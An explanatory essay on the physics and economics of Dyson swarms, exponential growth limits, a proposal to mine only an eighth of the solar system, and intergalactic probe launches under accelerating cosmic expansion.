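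Low temperatures help more with computing, because the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, is proportional to temperature. But the 300-kelvin swarm could erase only 2.2 times as many bits a second as the hotter one, which would do nearly nine times as much computing per square metre of collector. Wright concludes that very small, hot spheres generally make the best use of a limited amount of material.

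Wright also examined the "Matrioshka brain", Robert Bradbury's design for a giant computer made of nested shells, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. He found little or no advantage in the extra shells, because a single shell with ideal equipment could do nearly all the work that the temperature difference allows.

Solar panels would fall far short of these limits. The physicist Ian Marius Peters calculated that a sphere of ideal solar panels at Earth's distance from the Sun would run at about 400 kelvin and convert at most 25 percent of the light, according to pv magazine. Armstrong and Sandberg assume an efficiency of one third after all the losses in beaming the power, which would require something more efficient than these panels, such as the heat engines they propose.

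### Collisions and drifting mirrors

Armstrong and Sandberg say that the collectors would need careful coordination to avoid hitting each other, but they treat this as a minor difficulty because collectors have plenty of energy for steering. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated what would happen if the steering stopped. In a swarm with randomly tilted orbits, the average time before a collector hits another is roughly

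t ≈ P / (2πF),

where P is the orbital period and F is the fraction of the star's light that the swarm blocks. For a complete swarm at Earth's distance, this is 0.16 years, or about two months. At Mercury's distance, it is only two weeks.

Collectors on crossing orbits at Earth's distance from the Sun would hit each other at tens of kilometres per second, and each crash would produce many fragments that could destroy more collectors. Lacki estimates that this cascade would break up a complete swarm in 0.0063 years, a little over two days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) also concludes that a full swarm left to itself on random orbits would destroy itself at once. If the swarm blocked only 1 percent of the Sun's light, the average time before a collision would be a hundred times longer, about 16 years at Earth's distance.

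Lacki suggests a safer arrangement, with circular rings of collectors at slightly different distances from the Sun, each tilted a little more than the one inside it, so that no orbits cross and neighbouring collectors move in nearly the same direction. However, this leaves most of the space empty, and a dense swarm might need many millions of rings. Jupiter's gravity would also disturb the rings. Over roughly 150,000 years, it can turn a steeply tilted circular orbit at Earth's distance into a long, narrow one that crosses many others. Lacki expects Jupiter and Saturn to wreck an unattended swarm within a few million years.

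That is a serious problem for anyone hoping to find the remains of an ancient alien swarm, but a much smaller one for people maintaining their own. A sudden loss of control is the greater danger to a working swarm. If its orbits cross, a war or software fault that disabled the steering for a few weeks could turn the whole swarm into dust.

Hovering statites would collide more gently because they have no orbital speed, but they don't easily stay in place. Gravity and sunlight both weaken with the square of the distance, so a statite that balances at one distance balances at every distance, and a small push makes it drift. McInnes finds that close to the Sun, where the Sun's size affects the pressure of its light, the balance becomes unstable and a displaced statite accelerates away from its position.

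A dense cloud of statites could correct this without steering. Each statite shades those behind it, so the light weakens faster with distance than gravity does. Gravity therefore pulls back a statite that drifts outwards, and light pushes back one that drifts inwards. McInnes shows that this makes the cloud stable against small disturbances.

McInnes's result depends on a simplified model of a uniform cloud whose reflectors always face the same way. Statites further out must also be lighter, because less light reaches them to hold them up. Light scattered inside the cloud can also make it unstable again. Lacki adds that the Sun is slowly brightening, which would push statites out of the solar system within about 100,000 years unless someone adjusted them. For a civilisation that maintains its swarm, McInnes's result mainly means that the statites would need less steering.

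### Why Earth could use so little of the power

A swarm could easily make Earth uninhabitable. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, looked for a sphere of silicon solar panels that would keep Earth habitable. A complete sphere outside Earth's orbit would trap heat and warm the planet by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Complete spheres inside Earth's orbit would get too hot to work well or would interfere with the sunlight reaching Earth.

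Peters's compromise is a partial sphere 2.13 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. Its panels would cover 22 percent of the sphere and have a black outer surface to radiate heat away from the Sun. They would produce 1.56 × 10²⁵ watts, which is 4 percent of the Sun's output and about 800 billion times present energy use. Earth would warm by slightly less than 3 °C, which Peters compares to the warming greenhouse gases are on course to cause.

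The design needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40 percent of Mercury's mass. Mercury is mostly metal, so the builders would have to take apart a larger body or make the panels much thinner than the 0.2 millimetres these figures imply.

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would leave Earth in the dark. Earth would still receive about as much energy as now, but as infrared from the hot collectors, which plants cannot use. If the builders left a gap for sunlight, Earth would receive both the sunlight and the swarm's waste heat. Doubling the energy that Earth absorbs would warm it by about 50 °C. The builders would have to direct the waste heat away from Earth, or capture much less of the Sun's light.

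Even if the swarm itself did no harm, people on Earth could use almost none of its power. About 2,000 terawatts of new energy, one part in 190 billion of the Sun's output, would warm the planet as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Perfect solar panels covering the whole planet would supply about 170,000 terawatts, and *Waste Heat and Habitability* notes that mirrors or panels in space could provide more. But new energy would cause serious warming at little more than a hundredth of 170,000 terawatts.

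A much smaller swarm could supply Earth without overheating it. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* (Smith, 2022) proposes building 5.5 billion satellites on Mars and launching them into orbit around it with electromagnetic accelerators. Within fifty years of the start of construction, they would generate 18.35 terawatts, as much as the world used in 2019. But solar panels on Earth could supply that much while adding less heat, and without a factory on another planet or a power beam across tens of millions of kilometres.

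Nearly all the power of a large swarm would therefore have to be used in space, for example to run computers, supply settlements or launch probes to other galaxies. People on Earth could still benefit from the results of the computing.

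## The proposal to mine only one eighth of the solar system

In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2019) argue that as long as economic growth is exponential, humanity should use at most one eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials and leave the rest as wilderness. They want people to agree on a limit long before attempting anything on the scale of Armstrong and Sandberg's planned Dyson swarm, which would use up a whole planet.

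The limit covers planets, moons, asteroids and comets, but not the Sun. It might also exclude Jupiter, if its gravity makes its material too hard to extract. Elvis and Milligan define wilderness as places that people may visit and study but not use as a source of materials. Their main concern is that a growing economy could use up everything within reach before its people had time to adjust.

### Three doublings before the end

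Under steady growth, once people have used an eighth of a stock, three more doubling times take them to a quarter, a half and then all of it. Elvis and Milligan think people usually notice exponential growth too late. In 1859, someone released two dozen rabbits in Australia for hunters to shoot. Six years later there were 22 million, up from fewer than 3 million eleven months earlier.

They use iron as an example. An eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's reserves, and growing a millionfold takes 20 doublings. World iron production has doubled about every 20 years since 1800, or 3.5 percent growth a year. If the space economy grew at the same pace, it would reach the one-eighth limit in about 400 years, and the remaining seven eighths would last only another 60 years.

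The Club of Rome's formula for how long a stock lasts when its use grows gives a similar answer. The table shows how many years each stock would last if space mines started at the present output of Earth's mines, 1.6 billion tonnes of iron a year.

| Iron available | 1% growth | 2% growth | 3.5% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eighth of the belt's iron | 1,360 | 720 | 430 | 170 |
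| All of the belt's iron | 1,570 | 820 | 490 | 190 |
| Ten times as much | 1,800 | 940 | 560 | 210 |
| A thousand times as much | 2,270 | 1,170 | 690 | 260 |

With no growth, the belt's iron would last 625 million years. With 3.5 percent growth it would last 490 years, and a thousand times as much iron would add only 200 years. Slowing growth to 2 percent would add about 330 years. Space mining will start at much less than Earth's output, but starting at a thousandth of it would delay the dates for 3.5 percent growth by only 200 years.

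Elvis and Milligan estimate that the Kuiper Belt would add 60 years and the Oort cloud, a distant shell of comets around the solar system, another 80. Both figures look too low because Elvis and Milligan put the asteroid belt at half a percent of Earth's mass, more than ten times too high, which makes the outer regions look small by comparison. The masses they give for those regions, a tenth of Earth's mass and one Earth mass, would together add about 230 years if the material were as rich in iron as the asteroids. Much of it is ice, so the real gain would be smaller.

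### The same calculation for energy and atoms

The physicist Tom Murphy made a similar calculation for energy. At 2.3 percent growth a year, energy use rises tenfold every century. Starting from 12 terawatts, it would match all the sunlight that reaches Earth in about 400 years, the Sun's whole output in 1,350, and the starlight of the Milky Way in about 2,450. Murphy adds in *Growth Has an Expiration Date* (Scientific American) that waste heat would make Earth's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years. At the recent growth rate of 1.4 percent, starting from today's 19 terawatts, energy use would match the Sun's output in about 2,200 years and the galaxy's in about 3,900.

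*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives the time until growth reaches a limit as t = k/r, where r is the growth rate. For a flow such as sunlight, k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to present use. For the Sun's output, k is about 31, so people would need all of it in about 3,100 years at 1 percent annual growth. The rule also works for stocks, although k then also depends on the growth rate. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, to last about 25 billion years at present energy use, but only about 680 years if use grows 3 percent a year.

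Nachtrieb and Smith (the latter works at the rocket company Blue Origin) also consider energy use growing 15 percent a year, which would reach the Sun's limit in about 200 years. AI's electricity use has recently grown at roughly that rate, but AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. A small industry can grow that fast for a decade or two by taking power from other users or by building new plants quickly. AI's growth doesn't show that the whole world's energy use could grow at that rate for two centuries.

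In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applies the argument to the economy as a whole. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year for 8,200 years, it becomes 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's.

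Karnofsky concludes that growth of a few percent a year, which people now regard as normal, can last for only a short part of history. Growth could slow, a catastrophe could end it, or it could speed up and reach the limits much sooner. An economy that doubled every month would have to fit more than 100 of today's world economies into each atom within 20 years.

### Why expansion cannot keep up

A civilisation that kept spreading to other stars would keep finding new material, but it couldn't spread faster than light. After t years, it could at best fill a sphere of radius ct, where c is the speed of light. The sphere's volume is V = (4/3)π(ct)³, so its growth rate is

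(dV/dt)/V = 3/t.

After 150 years the sphere's volume is growing by 2 percent a year, and after 1,000 years by only 0.3 percent. The supply of matter and energy would grow at the same rate if stars were evenly spread, but the Milky Way's disc is only about 1,000 light years thick. Once the sphere is much wider than that, it gains new stars only around its rim, and the supply's growth rate falls to 2/t, where t is the number of years since expansion began. Expansion at a steady but lower speed gives the same growth rates but a much smaller sphere.

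Von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, credits this argument to a remark by Frank Drake, a pioneer of the search for alien signals. If a civilisation grows by 2 percent a year and spreads only as fast as its population requires, its frontier has to move at the speed of light once it is 150 light years from home. Von Hoerner expected this to take 500 years, because he counted 30,000 habitable planets within that distance. But his own figures imply 30,000 stars, not planets. He assumed that 6 percent of stars have a habitable planet, which would give about 1,900 planets, and the civilisation would fill them in about 380 years.

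Population growth has slowed since then. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) repeated the calculation with growth of about 0.9 to 1.2 percent a year and found that people would reach the limit between 2900 and 3400. They would never reach it if the population stopped growing.

In 2002 McInnes named this limit the "light cage" and suggested that a civilisation growing too fast might collapse when it reached it. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) uses a similar idea to explain why astronomers have found no sign of aliens. Civilisations that grow exponentially may exhaust their resources and collapse, so any that last would be slow-growing ones that have not yet reached us. Haqq-Misra and Baum think this makes it more likely that humanity also needs to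 slow down. But they accept that the dangerous limit might be a whole solar system instead of a planet, and that there may be another reason why we have found no sign of aliens.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) accepts that even modest exponential growth soon reaches physical limits, but rejects this as an explanation for why we see no aliens. That explanation treats a civilisation spread over many stars as a single economy, in which all the colonies fail together. Separate colonies could run short of resources at home and still send out ships. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) describes a civilisation that grows exponentially at its frontier and levels off in regions it has already filled. Such a civilisation could settle the whole galaxy in a few million years.

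Our failure to find aliens is therefore weak evidence about how humanity should grow. The 3/t rule is much better evidence, because it applies to any civilisation that cannot travel faster than light. Such a civilisation can still become enormous, but after the first few centuries most of its people will live in places where material use has stopped growing.

### Whether value can outgrow matter

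All these calculations concern physical things, but much of what people pay for is not physical. A better song or a more effective medicine need not contain more atoms than the one it replaces. Karnofsky's readers raised this objection, and he answers it in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. They can point out that over the past 75 years the world economy grew fourteenfold while energy use grew only sixfold.

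In that record, energy use per unit of output fell by about 1.1 percent a year, so most economic growth still came with growth in energy use. If the economy grew by 2 percent a year for 1,000 years without any extra energy, each unit of output would have to use about one 400-millionth as much energy as it does now. Making steel, moving people and heating homes all need a minimum amount of energy, so nearly all the growth would have to come from things that need almost none.

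Whether this is possible depends on how easily people can replace a scarce input with other things. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that energy accounts for 5 percent of spending and the elasticity is one half, which means that substitution is fairly difficult. Output Y then depends on energy E and all other inputs X as

Y = 1/(0.95/X + 0.05/E),

with all three equal to 1 today. If E stays at 1 while X grows without limit, output can never rise more than twentyfold. At 2 percent growth, the economy would get there in about 150 years, and energy would by then account for nearly all spending. If the elasticity is exactly 1, energy remains at 5 percent of spending and output can grow forever. Energy is cheap now, but that does not show which case applies, because its share of spending starts at 5 percent in both.

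Better technology has the same effect as having more of the scarce input, so new ideas could raise the ceiling. *One Cold Link*, by Karnofsky, recommends a paper by the economist Charles Jones that models ideas as getting harder to find, so income per person can keep growing at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. AI systems could do the research, but they also need matter and energy. Their number could eventually grow no faster than the sphere in the previous calculation, and growth from new ideas would slow with it.

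Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, tested the reply with extravagant assumptions. They imagined turning the entire mass of the Milky Way into people who each produce $1 million of value a year for 100,000 years. The total would represent an annual return of only 0.08 percent on everything humanity could invest today. If each person produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars' worth a year, the return would still be only 0.3 percent. To keep the economy growing at 2 percent a year for the whole period, each person would eventually have to produce about 10⁸³³ dollars' worth a year.

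These figures make endless growth look absurd but do not prove it impossible, because nobody knows how much value one mind could produce or enjoy. Sandberg and Manheim add a limit based on information. A region the size of the galaxy could store at most about 10¹³⁴ bits, so any mind inside it can tell only a finite number of outcomes apart. If current physics is right, value is therefore finite. But the limit is so high that 2 percent growth could continue for far longer than 100,000 years before reaching it. After 100,000 years, the size of the economy would be a number with fewer than 900 digits, while 10¹³⁴ bits could store a number with more than 10¹³³ digits.

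One reader of *The Upper Limit of Value*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, objects that physics could be wrong about this and puts the chance above 0.1 percent. The objection matters for calculating expected value, since even a small chance of an infinite amount has infinite expected value, but it is not a reason to expect the economy to keep growing.

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Statisticians calculate real growth by comparing each year with the one before, so a long series of small improvements can multiply to 10⁷⁰ without anyone ever judging one life to be 10⁷⁰ times better than another. Measured growth could in principle continue long after the use of materials had levelled off. But each improvement would still need a new arrangement of matter, and *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) notes that the part of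 the universe we can affect may allow only a finite number of possibilities. The reply therefore holds against a limit on materials such as Elvis and Milligan's, but it does not show that growth could stay exponential for thousands of years.

### Whether a fixed fraction is the right safeguard

A limit of one eighth gives 60 years' warning before the resources run out if use grows at 3.5 percent a year, 105 years at 2 percent, and 22 years at 10 percent. The limit is therefore least useful when growth is fastest. A rule that always gave 60 years' warning would let people use 30 percent of the stock at 2 percent growth, but only about a third of a percent at 10 percent. Elvis and Milligan chose not to set a lower limit, such as a sixteenth or a thirty-second, because small errors in the growth rate make long forecasts unreliable and people stop listening after a few false alarms. But if rapid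 automation speeds up growth, stopping at an eighth could easily be too late.

Once people reached the limit, they would have to recycle nearly everything as well as stop growing. If they kept mining iron at a constant rate, the remaining seven eighths would last only about 200 years in the 3.5 percent case. Elvis and Milligan expect space habitats to become good at recycling, but they point out that people will object to recycling the habitats they live in. If a civilisation lost 0.1 percent of its iron each year, it could replace the losses from the untouched seven eighths for 7,000 years. This would be possible only if the rule allowed people to use that material once growth had ended, a question Elvis and Milligan leave open.

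An eighth of the solar system is also hard to define. The proposal's suggested measures are surface area for planets and large moons, and mass for asteroids. Heavier use of one region could be allowed if people left more of a similar region alone. Mining on Ceres, the largest asteroid, might count double to encourage companies to go elsewhere. Such trades could let people take Mercury apart completely if they left Venus and Mars alone. Mercury has about 11 percent of the three planets' combined surface area and less than 6 percent of their mass, both below the limit of 12.5 percent.

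Anyone applying the rule would need to know how much material the solar system contains. Space agencies launch about 15 planetary missions a decade, and at that rate it would take 130 years to visit each of the solar system's nearly 200 round worlds once. Elvis and Milligan want a full inventory within about 40 years. Mining on Earth suggests that the estimates would keep changing. Copper reserves have more than tripled since 1970, despite decades of mining.

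### Who could enforce it

Existing space treaties don't limit how much people may take. Elvis and Milligan doubt that a single authority could ever control the whole solar system, so they expect governments and companies to negotiate. They partly credit Soviet rule for the survival of the ancient Białowieża Forest, on the border of Poland and Belarus, because the authorities could override anyone who wanted the land. But the Soviet Union collapsed, and much of the forest is now at risk.

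The proposal's best argument for agreeing on a limit early is that nobody makes money from the asteroids yet, so nobody has a reason to oppose it. But an agreement that requires no sacrifice today cannot bind people who would have to give up a great deal to keep it in 400 years. Groups would also have an incentive to cheat. One that ignored the limit and grew 1 percentage point faster than the others would become more than fifty times larger relative to them over that time, and might then be too powerful for them to stop.

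Opponents of any limit can argue that it may be unnecessary. Population growth is slowing, and world iron output did not rise in 2025. If asteroid iron became scarce, its price would rise and people would use less of it, as Julian Simon expected for metals on Earth. The price might rise too late, though, because asteroid iron could stay cheap until much of it was gone if machines kept getting better at extracting it. A permanent limit would also rule out seven eighths of the habitats that people could have built, which matters to anyone who wants a larger civilisation.

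There is no need to settle on a fraction soon. If space mines first produced a thousandth of Earth's present iron output, and their output grew by 3.5 percent a year, they would use about a billionth of the asteroid belt's iron in their first century. Surveying the asteroids and requiring companies to publish what they extract would cost far less than a binding limit, and would give later generations the information they need to set one.

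## Sending probes to other galaxies

Even a civilisation that spread at nearly the speed of light would eventually stop finding new stars, because space is expanding at an accelerating rate and carrying most galaxies out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) defines the "affectable universe" as the region that anything leaving here now could ever reach. Its radius is 16.5 billion light years, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars.

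Ord estimates the starlight in this region at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, a billion times his figure for the Milky Way, or about 30 doublings. An economy growing at 2 percent a year would double 30 times in about 1,050 years, but probes would need billions of years to reach most of the region's stars.

### How expansion limits reach

Cosmologists describe the expansion with a scale factor, a(t), which is the size of space at time t compared with its size now. It equals 1 today and will reach 2 in about 11 billion years, when the distances between far-apart galaxies will have doubled. Distances within the Local Group, made up of the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies, do not grow this way because gravity holds the group together.

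Dividing a distance by the scale factor gives the comoving distance, which stays roughly constant as space expands. It works like a grid attached to the galaxies. Light always travels one light year a year, but when the scale factor is 2, it needs two years to cross one light year of this grid. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, adds up the progress that light can still make:

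r = c ∫ dt/a(t), from now to the infinite future.

If the expansion of the universe becomes exponential, each billion years of travel adds less to the distance a probe can reach than the billion before, and the total distance is finite. Olson calculates a limit of 16.7 billion light years, slightly more than Ord's figure because they use slightly different measurements of the expansion.

The affectable universe, the part that anything we send out could ever reach, has less than 5 percent of the volume of the observable universe, which has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. Some reachable galaxies are already receding faster than light, but a signal can still catch up with them because the space it has already crossed keeps expanding behind it.

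The affectable universe loses about one light year of radius and three galaxies every year. That is only one part in 5 billion of the total, though some philosophers give the loss great moral weight. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years would put about 0.02 percent of the galaxies out of reach, 100 million years about 2 percent and a billion years about 20 percent. After 150 billion years, only the Local Group would be within reach. Faster probes could easily make up for a delay. Travelling at 51 percent of the speed of light instead of 50 would add 6 percent to the reachable volume, as much as a civilisation would lose by waiting 300 million years.

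### Reach at different speeds

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to take Mercury apart was meant to power a launch to other galaxies. They calculated how far probes could coast after leaving at three different speeds. The last column shows the result if the probes could keep up their speed.

| Launch speed | Greatest distance, coasting | Galaxies reached, coasting | Share of affectable universe, coasting | Share at constant speed |
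|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 10% | 51% |
| 99% | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion | 53% | 97% |

The shares are fractions of the volume. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, so their numbers look low next to Ord's 20 billion.

The expansion of space slows coasting probes relative to the galaxies they pass, which limits how far they can reach. A probe that leaves at 80 percent of light speed slows to about 55 percent by the time distances between galaxies have doubled. To avoid this, probes could stop along the way, build copies of themselves and launch the copies at full speed. Olson tested this on a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies, with no jump longer than 60 million light years. The routes were on average only 1.1 percent longer than straight lines.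 Each jump would take millions of years, so even a stop of several thousand years would add little to the travel time.

### Why the launch takes only hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg prefer to aim probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a replicator, a small factory that can copy itself. The replicator lands on an asteroid or planet, sets up solar collectors, and eventually builds a Dyson swarm around the local star. It then sends probes to other stars in that galaxy. Two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star there.

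"Eternity in Six Hours", a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, assumes a replicator with a mass of 30 grams. It gives the example of an acorn, which can have a mass of only a gram and grows into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. The replicator's instructions would add little mass, because DNA can store nearly 10²¹ bits per gram. The paper's upper limit is 500 tonnes, a figure taken from Robert Freitas's 1980 design for a self-copying probe.

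A fixed launcher near the Sun provides the initial speed, so the probe needs fuel only for braking. Near the speed of light, the rocket equation becomes

m₀/m₁ = e^((c/vₑ) artanh(Δv/c)),

where artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, rises without limit as Δv approaches the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a fusion rocket could have an exhaust speed of 8.4 percent of light speed. To stop from 80 percent, it would have to start with about 450,000 times its final mass. A 30-gram replicator therefore needs a probe of 13.6 tonnes, which they round up to 15.

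The launcher has to supply the probe's kinetic energy, (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 80 percent of light speed, γ is 1.67, and a 15-tonne probe has 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, as much as humanity now uses in a year and a half. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in an hour. The launch takes six hours because the swarm turns only a third of the sunlight into useful power and the launcher loses half of that.

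| Braking method | Launch speed | Probe mass | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

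The probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of space to slow them down, which works only for very distant galaxies.

Launch time rises in proportion to the mass of the replicator. If the replicator had to be a kilogram instead of 30 grams, the fusion launch would take eight days instead of six hours. The six-hour launch would use less than a millionth of the swarm's output if it were spread over 1,000 years.

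A launcher that accelerated probes at 10,000 times Earth's gravity would need a track about 600 million kilometres long, four times the distance from Earth to the Sun, to bring them to 80 percent of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that lasers or particle beams could push the probes instead.

### Braking after billions of years

Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency one of the two weakest parts of their design. They assume that the fission rocket releases 90 percent of the energy in its uranium. If it released only half, a 30-gram replicator would need about 3,500 tonnes of rocket instead of 31. Even then, launching all the fission probes would take only about two days of the Sun's output. Building a rocket that carries 100 million times its final mass in fuel might be much harder than powering its launch.

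These calculations leave out several things that would help the probe slow down. A magnetic sail could slow it by pushing against the target galaxy's magnetic field, and the expansion of space would also slow it. Once the fusion probe had slowed to 55 percent of light speed, it would need only about 50 kilograms of rocket to stop, compared with 13.6 tonnes at its original speed.

Some of the fuel would decay on the way, a problem they do not discuss. The fission rocket runs on uranium-235, which has a half-life of about 700 million years, so less than a tenth would remain after three billion years. The fusion reaction they use needs tritium, which has a half-life of 12 years. The probe would have to carry more stable materials, such as thorium and lithium, and make its fuel on arrival. Antimatter does not decay, but the probe would have to keep it from touching ordinary matter for billions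 of years. The whole launch would also need hundreds of millions of tonnes of antimatter, and physicists have so far made only billionths of a gram.

Every part of a probe would have to last the whole journey. Even at the speed of light, reaching half of the affectable galaxies would take 30 billion years, more than twice the present age of the universe. Stars would still be burning when the probes arrived, because the smallest ones last for trillions of years, but no one has built a machine that works after even a thousand years without maintenance.

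### Collisions with dust

The density of dust between galaxies is the other weak point that Armstrong and Sandberg identify. They assume that a probe can survive an impact of 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a grenade. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain of little more than a billionth of a gram hits that hard. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = e^(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the most distant galaxies this comes to 31 probes, which they round up to 40.

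Because these quantities are in the exponent, small errors in them greatly change the number of probes needed. With ten times as much dust, the number needed for each of those galaxies would rise from 31 to more than 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that this would make it difficult to get beyond the Local Group.

A wider probe would hit more dust. They assume that each probe can fold itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre during the flight. At the density of water, the 5-kilogram antimatter probe would then be a rod 50 metres long, and the 15-tonne fusion probe a rod 150 kilometres long. A spherical fusion probe would have tens of thousands of times the cross-section. By their dust figures, it would suffer more than 20,000 grenade-sized impacts on its longest journeys. It might survive with shielding and constant repairs, but without them two probes per galaxy would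 not be enough.

Short jumps would greatly reduce these problems. At 99 percent of light speed, only about 1.5 percent of the narrow probes would be lost over 60 million light years. A fission probe travelling that far at half the speed of light would lose about 11 percent of its uranium-235. Jumping from galaxy to galaxy therefore looks better than aiming at every galaxy directly, provided the replicators work at every stop.

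### Replicators and starships in 2026

Nobody has built a machine of any size that can copy itself from raw rock. Acorns show that a small object can build a large one, but they grow in soil, with air, liquid water and other living things. The replicator would have to start on a bare asteroid and also produce computer chips, launchers and nuclear rockets. The lunar factories that researchers have designed would need many tonnes of equipment just to start.

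In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, Olson (2020) also considers self-replication a greater challenge than speed. He describes spacecraft that travel at 20 percent of light speed as already practical for humanity. That was too optimistic. The best-known project of this kind, Breakthrough Starshot, began in 2016 with plans to push gram-sized sails to that speed with a huge ground-based laser. By 2025 it was on hold, and nobody had built the laser. The sails would also have flown past the nearest stars without stopping.

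Voyager 1, which left Earth in 1977, is still the fastest spacecraft leaving the solar system. It travels at 17 kilometres a second, or 0.006 percent of the speed of light, and is now about one light day away. Escaping the Milky Way from the solar system requires about 0.2 percent of light speed, and no spacecraft has reached half of that.

### Competition from other civilisations

Civilisations other than ours might also be expanding. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) models them as bubbles that appear at random and grow until they meet, with each galaxy going to whichever civilisation reaches it first.

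In Olson's main example, all civilisations expand at half the speed of light, and one appears every billion years in each unclaimed volume equal to a cube 4.6 billion light years across. About 88 percent of the universe would already be occupied. A civilisation that started today would end up with roughly 300,000 galaxies, about 1/8,000 of what it could have reached at that speed without rivals. The earliest civilisations would get hundreds of times more. Olson chose the rate of appearance for convenience, so the example shows how much a civilisation could lose by starting late but doesn't estimate the likely loss.

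Seeing even one rival would be bad news for a civilisation that wanted to expand. If the rival travelled at almost the speed of light, it would arrive soon after the light from the start of its expansion. Suppose that astronomers saw a rival just starting to expand 3 billion light years away, and that people set out at once at the same speed. By Olson's formula, people would get 35 percent of the volume they could have reached alone if both sides travelled at half the speed of light, 13 percent at 80 percent of light speed, and less than 1 percent at 99 percent. Above about 75 percent, increasing both sides' speed would reduce the total volume people got. Two rivals at that distance, 90 degrees apart in the sky, would block expansion in every direction if everyone travelled faster than about 76 percent of light speed.

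The chance of seeing a rival is much harder to estimate. Olson puts it at 1 − v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. The chance is therefore 88 percent at half the speed of light, but only 3 percent at 0.99 of light speed. The formula depends on the self-indication assumption, which favours theories in which more observers like us exist. Olson calls this assumption the weakest link in his argument, with good reason, since it lets him reach a confident estimate from almost no evidence about aliens.

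Humans appeared early in a universe where many stars will burn for trillions of years. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson and his co-authors explain this with "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly and visibly change the regions they control. Once these fill the universe, they leave no empty space where new civilisations can arise, so any civilisation must appear early. In their model, grabby civilisations already control a third to a half of the universe when a typical one begins. Because we see no such regions, they conclude that grabby civilisations must expand very fast if they exist.

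That conclusion would fail if expanding civilisations were hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether they would be visible, though it accepts that infrared surveys have found no obvious sign of a civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight. Ord adds that a patient civilisation could hide by delaying visible projects until their light could no longer reach a rival in time. An empty sky is therefore weak evidence that the 20 billion galaxies are free to take. But even a share of them could be very large, since *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) suggests that one expanding civilisation might control thousands of superclusters, which are collections of galaxy groups.

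### How changing dark energy would alter the limits

Ord's figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Physicists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if the density is constant. Results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey of millions of galaxies, suggest that w is changing.

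Cosmologists usually fit the data with w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where a is the scale factor. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reports that the combined data favour a w₀ above −1 and a wₐ below 0, which means dark energy is now weakening. Lea (2026) reports in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* that a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars adds to the evidence. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), the final results of another large galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard theory either.

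The evidence that dark energy is changing is not yet conclusive. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026) reports that leaving nearby supernovae out of DESI's first set of results removed most of the advantage of models in which dark energy changes. In the second set, measurements of galaxies and of the radiation left over from the Big Bang favoured a change even without supernovae. Bamonti (2026), in *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?*, warns that a different law of gravity could produce the same history of expansion, so the data do not show what is causing the change.

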